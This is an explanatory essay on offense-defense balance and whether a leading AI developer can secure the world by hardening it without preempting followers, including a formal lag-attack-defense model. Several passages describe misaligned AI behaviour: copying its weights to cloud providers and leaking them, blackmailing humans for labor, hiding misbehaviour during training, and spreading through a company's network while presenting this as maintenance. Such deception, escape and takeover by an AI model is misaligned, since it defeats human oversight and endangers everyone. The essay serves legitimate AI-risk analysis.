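# Offense-Defense Balance and Whether an AI Lead Can Be Secured Without Preemption

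## The question: can a leader stay safe without stopping its followers?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, compares what an attacker and a defender must each invest to prevail. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight, as Lohn (2025) recounts in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Writers on AI risk now apply it to what happens after one project becomes the first to build AI systems far more capable than today's. Others will build comparable systems later, and these may be unsafe even if the first project's are safe. The first project then has to decide whether to stop the others or to protect the world against whatever they build.

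Suppose one company's AI is better than any rival system at doing research, writing software and finding security holes, and is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. Two competitors are a month behind. A fourth project, in another country, is six months behind and has a *misaligned AI*, one that training has left with goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Its developers may not know this. The company in front is the *leader* and the other three are *followers*. A follower's *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it, which is also the leader's lead over that follower. States, criminal groups and AI systems acting on their own can be followers too.

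The gaps in this case come from AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a detailed fictional scenario in which two American companies trail the leader by a month and a Chinese one by more than six. In that scenario the misaligned system starts inside the leading company, the reverse of the case here. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, puts the other companies three to nine months behind. None of these figures is a measurement, and the scenarios are more useful for showing how a lag can change. At one point in *AI 2027*, the Chinese follower is two months behind, and the gap will probably widen because its AIs speed up its research tenfold while the leader's AIs provide a 25-fold speedup. In the 2026 scenario, the follower steals the leader's best model and has nearly caught up within weeks.

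The leader may also be unable to tell which follower is dangerous. In the AI Futures Project scenario, AIs from two rival companies spend a week running hundreds of tests on each other, and the human experts who read the results still cannot be sure which one is misaligned.

### Two ways to use a lead

*Hardening* means making likely targets (software, people, infrastructure) harder to damage. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum essay of July 2025, Barten and Martin list examples: screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens, designing vaccines faster, proving mathematically that critical code does what it should, and countering drones. An advantage is that the leader need not know who the attacker will be. But hardening takes money, and some of the tools can also help attackers. Software that helps owners find and fix security flaws will also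 help intruders find them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

*Preemption* means using sabotage, force or coercion to stop or disable a follower before it can attack. The American government in *AI 2027* draws up such plans. It could use emergency powers to take the datacenters of trailing domestic companies and give them to the leader, and as a last resort it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters. Its diplomats also consider an arms control treaty. Under a treaty, followers would stop because they had agreed to, so it is neither hardening nor preemption.

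Strategists use "preemption" more narrowly. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, reserves it for striking an adversary that is about to attack, and gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the archetype. A strike against a more distant threat is "prevention": the attacker would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility and the 2003 invasion of Iraq were preventive. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually does not accept preventive ones. Because the two follow similar logic, RAND uses "anticipatory attack" for the whole range between them, and from here on "preemption" has that wide sense. Most of what an AI leader might do under this name, such as disabling a project that is still months from a dangerous capability, would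 be prevention in the strategists' vocabulary and so have weaker legal standing.

The leader's position is *secured* when no follower can cause a catastrophe or take control. Theft, fraud, outages and even deadly attacks could continue in a secured world. Even this standard is hard to meet, because defenses have to work in every relevant domain at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper on the strategic options for governing advanced AI, calls this "a very strong requirement" and is pessimistic about a world of light regulation in which defensive technology keeps pace. Barten and Martin make the same point with what they call the single domain theorem: if offense can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the entire defense fails. This follows from the meaning of "sufficient" and is hardly a theorem, but it does mean that strong defenses in one domain can't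 offset weak ones in another. Excellent software security, for example, would not make up for having no defense against an engineered virus.

### The offense-defense balance

For the leader's choice, the offense-defense balance is best defined as how much money, effort or time a defender must spend to stop an attack, compared with what the attacker spends. Suppose a malicious program costs $1 million to build and a hospital can block it for $50,000. The balance then favors the hospital by twenty to one. A domain is *defense-dominant* if defending is generally cheaper or faster than attacking. If blocking the program cost the hospital $20 million, and that ratio were typical, the domain would be *offense-dominant*. Time alone can decide which side has the advantage. A vaccine that takes a year does little against a pathogen that takes a month to make and spread, however cheap the vaccine is.

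A side with more resources can tolerate a balance that somewhat favors offense. In *AI 2027*, the leader holds 20 percent of the world's computing power and the main Chinese follower holds 10 percent. If computing power were all that mattered, the leader could match the follower's attacks even if defense took twice as much computing power as offense, but not if it took a hundred times as much.

Other definitions are in use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with weak cyber defenses, defines the balance by how much each side must invest, relative to the other, to win, which is close to the definition above. Lohn finds the term applied to the damage attacks do, the power to coerce, and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords, and he doubts that anyone could or should define a single balance covering all of them. A forum essay, *You Don't Understand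 the Offense-Defense Balance*, treats the existence of such a balance as the first misconception to correct. Lohn would rather ask which way AI shifts the balance than where it now stands. That seems right for most policy, since pushing toward defense is good from any starting point. But a leader choosing between hardening and preemption also needs to know where the balance stands, because if the starting point is very bad, a follower may still be able to do fatal harm after a shift toward defense.

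The balance differs between domains because the work of defending differs. Once someone has written a software fix, it costs almost nothing to copy, though somebody still has to install it. A vaccine has to be manufactured and then given to each person. Soldiers on the defensive have cover and prepared ground, and Lohn cites an old rule of thumb that an invading army needs three times the defender's numbers. Many people believe the attacker has the advantage in cyber conflict, but there is no consensus. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat AI as mostly neutral in itself and note that the same system can favor offense in one application and defense in another.

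This is also why a leader can be ahead and still be unprotected. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that a very capable model for predicting protein structure may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. The paper adds that performance in a field can approach a ceiling, where the leader has little or no advantage. Whether defense is feasible then depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense.

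The balance can also change within one domain as both sides invest more. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this effect differs greatly between military technologies, with missiles likely favoring the attacker as investment grows. Much of the later literature cites their work. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, they also applied the idea to cybersecurity, examining what happens when attacker and defender both invest more.

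In software, which side gains from extra spending could depend on how much both sides already spend. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently on equal budgets. If each has a one in ten chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker will know of an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed (10 × 0.1 × 0.9). If larger budgets raise that chance to one half, the average rises to 2.5. If both sides can afford to find every flaw, it falls to zero, provided the defender fixes them before the attacker strikes. So as both sides search more, the defender becomes less safe at first and then safer. AI makes searching cheaper for everyone, and whether that helps the attacker or the defender of a given program depends largely on how likely both sides already are to find its flaws.

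### How a misaligned follower differs from a rival state

Much of the theory comes from studying conflict between states, and a misaligned AI would differ from a state in ways that mostly make the leader's task harder.

Threats may not deter an AI system that expects its developers to delete or replace it, because it has much less to lose than a government, which risks its cities, its economy and its own survival if it attacks. Barten and Martin argue that such a system might reasonably attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail, since the alternative is certain defeat. Suicide terrorists pose a similar problem because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes, it is hard to impose the costs of retaliation on them. A bargain may still be possible. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the misaligned system considers a deal with humans over future resources as an alternative to taking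 over.

Unlike a state, which is tied to its territory, a misaligned AI may copy itself into many countries within days. The scenario's AI first sends its own parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) to cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud providers, then arranges for them to leak onto every public platform it can reach. After that, any government with enough computing power can run it, and destroying the datacenter where it began achieves little. Earlier in the scenario, however, the AI keeps escape as a last resort, because an escaped copy would have little computing power and no powerful allies. Where computing power is plentiful, the number of copies alone could be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs with no more than human ability could come to outnumber humans and command more resources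 than they do.

A misaligned AI also may not need the world to stay habitable. A human conqueror normally wants to use the land and people afterwards, which rules out weapons that would ruin both. An AI does not need breathable air or harvests, so it could use a pathogen that no government would release. This holds fully only once machines can keep power stations and chip factories running. Until then, a misaligned AI would need human labor, which it might buy or obtain by blackmail.

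The two kinds of adversary can overlap. The intelligence agencies in *AI 2027* worry most that an escaped AI would ally with a foreign power for protection. A leader that moved against such an AI would be attacking the state that sheltered it.

### Why the defense has to cover everyone

In classical offense-defense theory each state defends itself, but Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the defender, because the effects of releasing an advanced AI system are global. An AI leader likewise has to consider society's defenses as well as its own. An engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe even if the leader's staff and datacenters were unharmed. Poorly protected places elsewhere would also give a misaligned follower resources to grow, including servers to run on and money to steal.

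The hospital in the earlier example could block a $1 million attack for $50,000, one-twentieth of what the attacker spent. But if the attacker can choose among ten thousand hospitals and each must buy its own protection, the hospitals together must spend $500 million, or 500 times as much as the attacker. A defense that one party can build once and share with all the others would lower that ratio, so the cost of spreading a defense can matter more than the cost of inventing it.

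The weakest targets are also the least able to pay for defense. Lohn notes that small organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people, and that America's critical infrastructure spans sixteen sectors, largely under state and local management, with systems too varied and numerous to defend easily. The leader owns almost none of these targets, and Barten and Martin stress that it could not intervene freely to protect them. An aligned AI working for a private security firm has few legal options outside its clients' systems. One working for the police can act only within the state's territory and only after someone has broken a law, and one working for an army risks starting a war. A misaligned AI can ignore all of these limits, though the defender would have lawful access to money, staff and official cooperation that the attacker might lack.

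### The conditional thesis

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, observes that it is "harder to stop explosions than to set them off". Whether a leader can stay safe without stopping its followers depends on whether this holds across the domains that matter, which is an open question. If defending is cheaper and faster than attacking in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, the leader can use its lead to harden the world against attack and let the followers arrive. If attacking is cheaper or faster in even one of those domains, a single misaligned follower may stay dangerous however far behind it is, and hardening alone may not be enough.

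Several kinds of evidence, of unequal strength, bear on which condition holds. Reasoning and formal models can identify the quantities that matter, such as the lag and the time needed to deploy a defense, but not their values. History provides real outcomes, from wars and from the years when only one country had the atomic bomb, but those cases had humans on both sides. Controlled tests measure what particular AI systems can do in software or biology under chosen conditions, and field records show what attackers and defenders achieve outside tests. There is no record of an aligned leader facing a misaligned follower, so the evidence on that case is limited to scenarios, war games and expert judgment, all of which depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

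## Arguments for tolerating followers and for stopping them

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky called the leader's predicament the deployment problem. A developer close to building extremely powerful AI may cause a global catastrophe if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may get there first. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about everyone else. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the runners.

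Karnofsky sorts developers into cautious ones, who take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones. He hopes that at any given time the cautious developers together have the power to "contain" the rest, meaning to keep them from deploying misaligned AI or to keep such AI from causing a catastrophe once deployed. Keeping a developer from deploying its AI may take preemption, though a treaty or a regulator might also manage it. Limiting the damage after deployment is mostly a matter of hardening. Karnofsky wanted cautious developers to work on both, but a leader with limited time has to decide how much to rely on each, and can reasonably argue for favoring either.

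### The case for letting followers arrive

The argument for tolerance has four premises:

1. The leader's AI is aligned, and the leader uses it to protect others.
2. The leader builds defenses before any follower can launch a catastrophic attack.
3. Those defenses keep working as followers become more capable.
4. The defenses reach everyone whose exposure could lead to a catastrophe.
5. Therefore no follower can cause a catastrophe or take control, and the leader doesn't need to stop any of them.

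A leader is poorly placed to judge whether its own AI is aligned. Karnofsky says that training an AI not to misbehave may instead teach it to hide what it would do once humans could no longer stop it. He calls this the King Lear problem, since it is hard to predict how people will treat you once they have power over you from how they behave beforehand. A system could be safe enough to sell and still be dangerous. He also expects developers to be biased toward thinking their own systems safer than their rivals'. A mistake would be especially dangerous in defensive work, which gives an AI unusual access. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that cyber defenses might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human oversight. A leader that was wrong about its own AI could therefore give a misaligned system control over the networks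 it meant to protect.

Karnofsky calls building defenses early "defensive deployment". The leader holds a powerful system back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploys it urgently. The leader's AIs find and fix security holes, which leaves fewer for a similarly capable attacker. They also compete with misaligned AIs for money and allies.

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why the leader can usually expect to have better tools. As chips become cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers can afford to train a model with a given level of ability. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the biggest spender build more capable models, so the leader tends to stay ahead even as others gain its older capabilities. It can also run more copies of its models, or run them faster, which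 helps even in fields where a better model no longer makes much difference.

This advantage is largest against individuals and small groups. A state or a big company can train models much closer to the leader's. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, or a spy steals them, followers get the model without paying to train it. The argument for tolerance assumes a leader that puts safety ahead of capability, and doing so may also shrink the lead. A company may not build defenses for the rest of society unless a government pays it to.

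In a late 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a defensive strategy that depends less on a single leader, which he calls *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants to speed up the technologies that make attacking harder, rather than speed up or slow down technology in general. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded around March 2024, he gave Switzerland as a model. Its mountains helped protect it from its neighbors, and he thinks this protection is part of why its liberal government survived. Defensive technology would give other places similar protection. The four kinds he has in mind are large-scale physical defense (including local supplies of power and food), defense against disease, computer security, and defense against scams and misinformation. The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy. Many people and companies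 can build these defenses independently, so the plan doesn't fail just because one leader turns out to be misaligned or power-hungry.

Buterin also argues that some defenses would hold against stronger attackers. If every programmer could run an extremely capable bug finder before releasing code, they could remove the bugs before attackers with the same tool saw it. Once a program has no flaws left to exploit, a smarter attacker gains nothing by searching it. Buterin considers this a plausible but distant endpoint for software. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted that the argument carries over to biology, because nobody can rewrite human bodies the way a programmer rewrites code.

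However, some biological defenses don't have to be redesigned for each new threat. An air filter works equally well on new and old viruses. Buterin imagines a worst-case airborne plague that kills 45 percent of those infected and spreads from each case to 18 others if nobody takes precautions. He thinks good indoor air cleaning could cut that number to nine or lower. At nine, the outbreak would still grow explosively, and vaccines, masks and isolation would have to prevent eight of every nine remaining infections to stop the growth. So filters would make the outbreak easier to control, but they could not replace the other measures.

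The hardest premise to satisfy is probably that defenses reach everyone. Buterin complains that many useful steps have stalled since COVID, even though they would take no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money. Critics have asked him who will pay for d/acc, and what use a 50-year program would be if dangerous AI arrives in five. He answers that he is very unsure about timing, so some work on each timescale makes sense. That approach is reasonable for a philanthropist, but a leader whose followers are six months behind needs defenses that are ready in six months. Its AI might design an excellent air filter in a day, but people would still have to manufacture it and install it in millions of buildings.

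### The case for stopping them

The opposing argument starts from the possibility that at least one important domain favors attack:

1. In some domain where an attack could be catastrophic, attacking is cheaper or faster than defending.
2. One successful attack in that domain is enough.
3. Not every follower will be aligned.
4. Threats of retaliation will not restrain a misaligned follower.
5. Therefore the leader has to stop followers before they are able to attack.

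The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), before the current debate about AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, there is no reliable global governance, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would use the weapon even at great cost to themselves. This could happen without any AI being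 misaligned, but advanced AI makes the problem more urgent if it speeds up invention, and a misaligned AI would add another kind of actor willing to use such a technology.

Bostrom's hypothesis does not identify which technologies are black balls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that AI is often offense-dominant and argues this for two domains. In biology, defenses against an engineered pathogen take a long time to develop, while the pathogen multiplies by itself, and many viruses still have no cure. In critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, the problem is *patch lag*, the time between a fix becoming available and its installation on the systems that need it. This can last years or decades, because operators often can't interrupt a running system, the company that wrote the software may have gone out of business, or other equipment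 may work only with the old version.

Both parts of their case are about speed. The biological part seems strongest for countermeasures that scientists have to develop after a new pathogen appears, and weaker for air filters and protective equipment that people can put in place beforehand. The infrastructure part concerns neglected systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. So "often" is about right, and a leader that can shorten the delays could be an exception.

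A forum post on offense-dominant weapons and concentration of power goes further and concludes that d/acc cannot work. It argues that launching two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several, and that an attacker facing expensive missile interceptors could hide a bomb in a shipping container instead. It also claims that defensive spending must grow exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, while offensive spending grows only linearly. The claim about exponential growth seems too strong. If there are ten separate ways to attack and each costs $1 billion to block, the defender's spending grows linearly, to $10 billion. That could still be ruinous, particularly if there is an eleventh way that nobody has thought of.

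It is easier to accept that some follower will be misaligned. Karnofsky argues that even if building a safe AI took only about 10 percent more effort than building a dangerous one, the situation would be nerve-wracking, because with many developers, some might not make the extra effort. If each of 20 followers independently had a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 50 followers it would be 92 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since developers copy each other's methods. A leader could also lower them all by publishing its safety techniques, as Karnofsky recommends. An aligned follower can be dangerous too, because, as Barten and Martin point out, some owners may want their AI to take over.

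Whether deterrence works depends on what the attacker has to lose. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the attack goes undetected and loses *L* if the defender detects it, which happens with probability *d*. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 100, a detection rate above about 9 percent deters the attack. Some security writers call this the attacker's dilemma, and one forum post uses it to argue that a world without a single enforcer can still be stable, because large attacks are easier to notice and any human accomplice might leak the plan. But for an AI that expects its developers to delete it anyway, *L* is close to zero, so almost no detection rate will deter it. An AI that expects to stay in service and grow stronger has something to lose, so it may wait.

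Detection can still help if it comes before the attack's irreversible step and somebody can act on it. An intruder has to stay hidden through the whole operation. If an attack takes ten steps and each carries an independent 20 percent risk of discovery, it has an 11 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Seth Herd objects in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that an AI far more intelligent than humans could hide its assets underground or in space and attack only when it had a weapon nobody had planned for.

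Deterrence may also work on the people who build the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already approaching Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a standoff in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A government that expects to lose its datacenters may hold back even if its AI would not. So the claim that deterrence fails is fairly convincing for an escaped AI but much less so for one a government still controls. Deterrence would also fail if the developers did not know their project was dangerous or thought they could hide it.

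### The defender has to obey the law

An *intent-aligned* AI does what its owner wants, and the owner is legally responsible for what it does. A defender therefore can't easily escape legal limits that a misaligned attacker can ignore. The leader could break the law, but Barten and Martin expect a public backlash that grows with the AI's power. In the extreme case, the AI might have to take over the world just to operate slightly outside the law, which would defeat the purpose of an aligned defender. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers or take charge of the leader's AI themselves, but those powers could also threaten the public. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown say that protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring their private messages.

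Legal limits restrict preemption even more than hardening. Barten and Martin point out that a government with political support can already block an AI project without using advanced AI. Without that support, blocking the project is illegal, even if the government has an aligned AI. So a law-abiding leader is limited more by a lack of permission than by a lack of capability, at least within its own country.

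### Can strong domains make up for weak ones?

A year before Barten and Martin published their single domain theorem, under which one lost domain can be enough, Buterin answered a similar argument from Wei Dai, a computer scientist and cryptographer. Responding to Buterin's essay, Dai said he expected AI to speed up research in every direction at once, so that a single offense-dominant line of research might be enough to cause extinction. When 80,000 Hours put this to Buterin, he replied that one offense-dominant domain is not a failure by itself because defense-dominant domains can compensate for it. He noted that cannons made castles obsolete, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago.

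Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on the route an attack has to take. The theorem covers, for example, a small group with its own laboratory, a trained virologist and a machine that makes DNA. The group runs a follower's AI offline on its own computers and uses it to design a pathogen. The leader has secured the world's software, and every DNA supplier screens its orders, but the group doesn't need to break into anything or order anything suspicious. Only biological defenses, such as filters and vaccines, can stop the attack.

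A misaligned AI might have the same design but no laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread a mixture of bioweapons. To do this, the AI might have to break into the robots, pay for materials without alerting a bank, and get DNA past a supplier's screening. If these steps failed 90, 50 and 80 percent of the time, respectively, the plan would succeed 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2), even if biological defenses were useless against the finished pathogen. In this case, strong defenses in other domains do compensate for weak biological ones. They compensate less well if the AI can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, each failure would probably alert the defenders. The AI might also find a way around these steps, such as hiring someone who already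 has a laboratory.

Barten and Martin's own example is closer to the second case than to the first. In it, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. A good defense in software security, human judgment or control of the weapon would stop that attack. Buterin's example of cannons doesn't resolve the question either, because societies could survive the loss of a castle and the theorem covers only unsurvivable losses. It seems best to treat the theorem as true but narrower than it sounds. For any domain where defense is weak, the leader has to ask whether an attacker could cause a catastrophe there without first getting past a strong defense in another domain.

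### What else could stop a follower

If a domain has no such protection, dangerous followers must not be able to act in it. The leader needs to attack them preemptively only if gentler methods would fail.

One alternative is to control what an attacker needs besides AI. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest restricting laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which could keep people from making a pathogen even after the knowledge has spread. Governments can also control what a developer needs to build the AI. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down models that cause harm, and regulators could watch the largest computing clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips roughly as governments track nuclear material. These controls probably work best against groups without state backing. They also weaken with time, because the computing power needed for a given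 capability keeps falling.

Developers could also agree to pause together when tests reveal a capability that is too dangerous. Pilz, Heim and Brown think this would probably work only while few developers have the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues are more dismissive of voluntary pauses, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause and that nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped. They expect states to break treaties that have no threat of force behind them. If so, agreements may depend partly on the possibility of a preemptive strike. But a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, and a state that strikes only those who break an agreement is in a better position than one that strikes every project behind its own.

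Monitoring would support both controls and agreements. Karnofsky notes that the United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programs without asking permission, and could do the same for large AI projects. Rival developers might also let each other's AIs inspect their work, if those AIs reported only signs of danger. Buterin thinks monitoring was easier for nuclear weapons because it was clear what was forbidden. He doesn't know what the equivalent rule would be for advanced AI.

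Preemption would then be left for a follower that refuses any agreement, can get the chips and materials it needs, and is outside the reach of the leader's own government. Such followers may well exist. But preemption has difficulties of its own, and offense dominance makes several of them worse:

- The leader has to find the follower. A project hidden well enough to escape monitoring is likely to escape a strike too.
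- Preemption has to work every time. A leader that stops each dangerous follower with 90 percent reliability has only a 35 percent chance of stopping ten in a row.
- If attacking is cheap, a follower that already has the capability may use it when it sees the strike coming. The leader would therefore have to act early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.
- Rivals can reason the same way about the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would not wait quietly for an American project to win, and they note that satellites could easily observe such a project and that it would be vulnerable to attack.

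A leader that managed all this would have to keep doing it for as long as the dangerous technology existed. The forum post on concentration of power accepts this. It suggests, in the form of a question, that the United States and China will monopolize the most advanced AI and keep everyone else from building it. Most people might still live well, the post argues, because AI would create so much wealth that a few rulers with a slight concern for others could support everyone at little cost to themselves. Buterin is more worried. He told 80,000 Hours that the global machinery needed to enforce a pause on AI would attract people who wanted to use it for other ends, and that many people who might trust their own government with such power would not trust a major government picked at random. His worry seems more serious, because people living under the monopoly could not make their rulers keep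 caring about them.

### How a follower could win without attacking

Suppose instead that defending takes fewer resources and less time than attacking in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic. Followers might still gain control in ways that no defender would recognize as an attack.

One is subversion from inside, which Barten and Martin illustrate with a story about an AI that passes its developers' safety tests and goes to work in a company's network. It copies itself across connected systems and describes this as making the network more reliable. Each step resembles its normal job. Strong outer defenses don't help, because the company itself let the AI in. In the story, security software and wider monitoring detect the pattern in time, and humans shut the AI down. But an AI in a better position might be running the monitoring. A leader that uses its own AI to strengthen the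 world's defenses therefore has to check that AI too, ideally with systems that don't share its flaws.

The other route is slow accumulation of wealth and influence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control of AI through a long series of sensible decisions. Companies that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that don't. Managers come to depend on systems they can't follow, and eventually switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods. A misaligned AI could take part in this lawfully. Barten and Martin observe that if an AI can take over without breaking the law, nobody has the legal right to stop it.

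Karnofsky answers that a misaligned AI would struggle to get rich if it had to compete with safe AIs of similar ability. How much this helps depends on growth rates. Suppose a misaligned follower controls 0.1 percent of the world's wealth. If its wealth grows at the same rate as everyone else's, its share stays at 0.1 percent. If its wealth grows by 30 percent a year while the rest grows by 10 percent, it owns half of everything in about 41 years. If the rates are 12 and 10 percent, reaching half takes nearly four centuries. A misaligned AI might well grow faster than its competitors, since it could reinvest nearly everything it earned and ignore costs that safe competitors accept, and hardening does not prevent this. A leader that tolerates followers would need governments to notice a small owner whose wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's, and to have a lawful way of limiting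 it before it becomes too important to restrain.

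## Formal models of lag, attack and defense

The case for tolerating followers assumes that the leader can finish its defenses before any follower can launch a catastrophic attack. Whether this holds depends on how several lengths of time compare. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduced the comparison to two simple inequalities in a draft paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They used them to study whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligent AI or several. The same inequalities show how far behind followers must be for a leader to harden the world instead of striking first.

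### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model has a leader and a follower, both of them AIs that seek power, and four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (TT) begins when an AI comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- *Lag time* (LT) separates the start of the leader's takeoff from the start of the follower's.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
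- *Defense time* (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defense.

An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a target with no defense in place. Suppose the leader attacks and the follower defends. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack arrives at TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attack succeeds if it comes first. Takeoff time is on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves:

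AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes the leader six months, a defense takes the follower four, and the follower starts three months late. The attack arrives in month six, but the defense would not be ready until month seven, so the follower loses even though defending is faster than attacking.

The result depends on eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue other goals.
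2. The leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as they can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack succeeds if the target has not completed a defense, and otherwise fails.
6. There is only one round.
7. Neither AI knows what the other has chosen to do.
8. The two cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four later in the paper and discuss the rest more briefly.

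Takeoff time drops out of the simple model because of the fifth assumption, that a completed defense stops an attacker of any strength. Nick Bostrom had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the shape of takeoff does matter. In an example of his that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A leader six months ahead then becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. This makes no difference in the simple model. The fifth assumption might hold for software with no flaws left in it, but it seems much less likely to hold for a defense that a stronger attacker can overwhelm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open which kind of model is better.

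### The lag a defending leader needs

Now let the leader defend while the follower attacks. The leader's defense is ready at TT + DT and the follower's attack arrives at LT + TT + AT, so the defense holds if DT < AT + LT. Rearranging gives the lag that a defending leader needs:

LT > DT − AT

In other words, the lag has to be longer than the extra time defending takes. The table applies both inequalities to three cases, with times in months.

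| Attack time | Defense time | Lag needed for hardening to work | Lag needed for a first strike to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | more than 18 | any |
| 6 | 8 | more than 2 | any |
| 12 | 6 | any | more than 6 |

If attacking is faster than defending, a first strike works at any lag, but hardening works only if the lag is longer than the difference between the two times. If defending is faster, these conditions are swapped. The leader therefore has a choice only when the lag is longer than that difference. A leader six months ahead could choose either option in the second case, but in the first it would be a year short of the lead that hardening needs.

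The model is simpler than the real problem because it uses one attack time and one defense time for everybody. A follower might attack the world with a pathogen, while the leader might attack the follower by sabotaging its datacenters. Suppose the follower needs 6 months to produce the pathogen, the world needs 24 months to prepare for it, and the lag is 3 months. Hardening fails because 24 is more than 6 + 3. If the leader needs 5 months to arrange the sabotage and the follower needs only 1 month to copy its model onto hidden servers, the strike fails too, because 5 is more than 3 + 1. With a single pair of times, the leader always has at least one option that works, but with separate times it may have none. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it would be easy to give each AI its own times, though this would mean estimating more numbers.

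They also doubt that the model fits a conflict between AIs and humans. They had cybersecurity in mind, where one good attack might destroy an AI and one good defense might protect it permanently, and they think disempowering humanity would look more like a conventional war. Applying the formula to the defense of a whole society therefore goes beyond its intended use, and "defense time" has to mean the time until filters, vaccines or software fixes have reached enough people to prevent a catastrophe.

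A defensive head start would shorten the required lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest one in which human engineers find and fix a system's weaknesses before its AI has to defend itself. A leader hardening the world could do the same. If it started ten months before it reached the dangerous capability, the first case in the table would need a lag of 8 months instead of 18. Speeding up attack and defense by the same factor would also shorten the lag. If AI halved both times, to 3 months for attack and 12 for defense, the required lag would fall from 18 months to 9. But if AI halved only the attack time, because people still had to build and install the defenses by hand, the required lag would rise to 21 months.

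Limiting resources has the opposite effect. In the paper's example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defense takes 50, and the lag is 51, so the leader's strike just succeeds. If scarcer resources make attack and defense each take 50 percent longer, the strike fails, because 150 is more than 75 + 51. The paper counts this as an improvement because its goal is for several AIs to survive. But if attacking is faster than hardening the world, a leader trying to harden it would be worse off, unless the scarcity also held its followers back. If attack time rose from 6 to 9 months and hardening time from 24 to 36, the lag it needed would rise from 18 months to 27.

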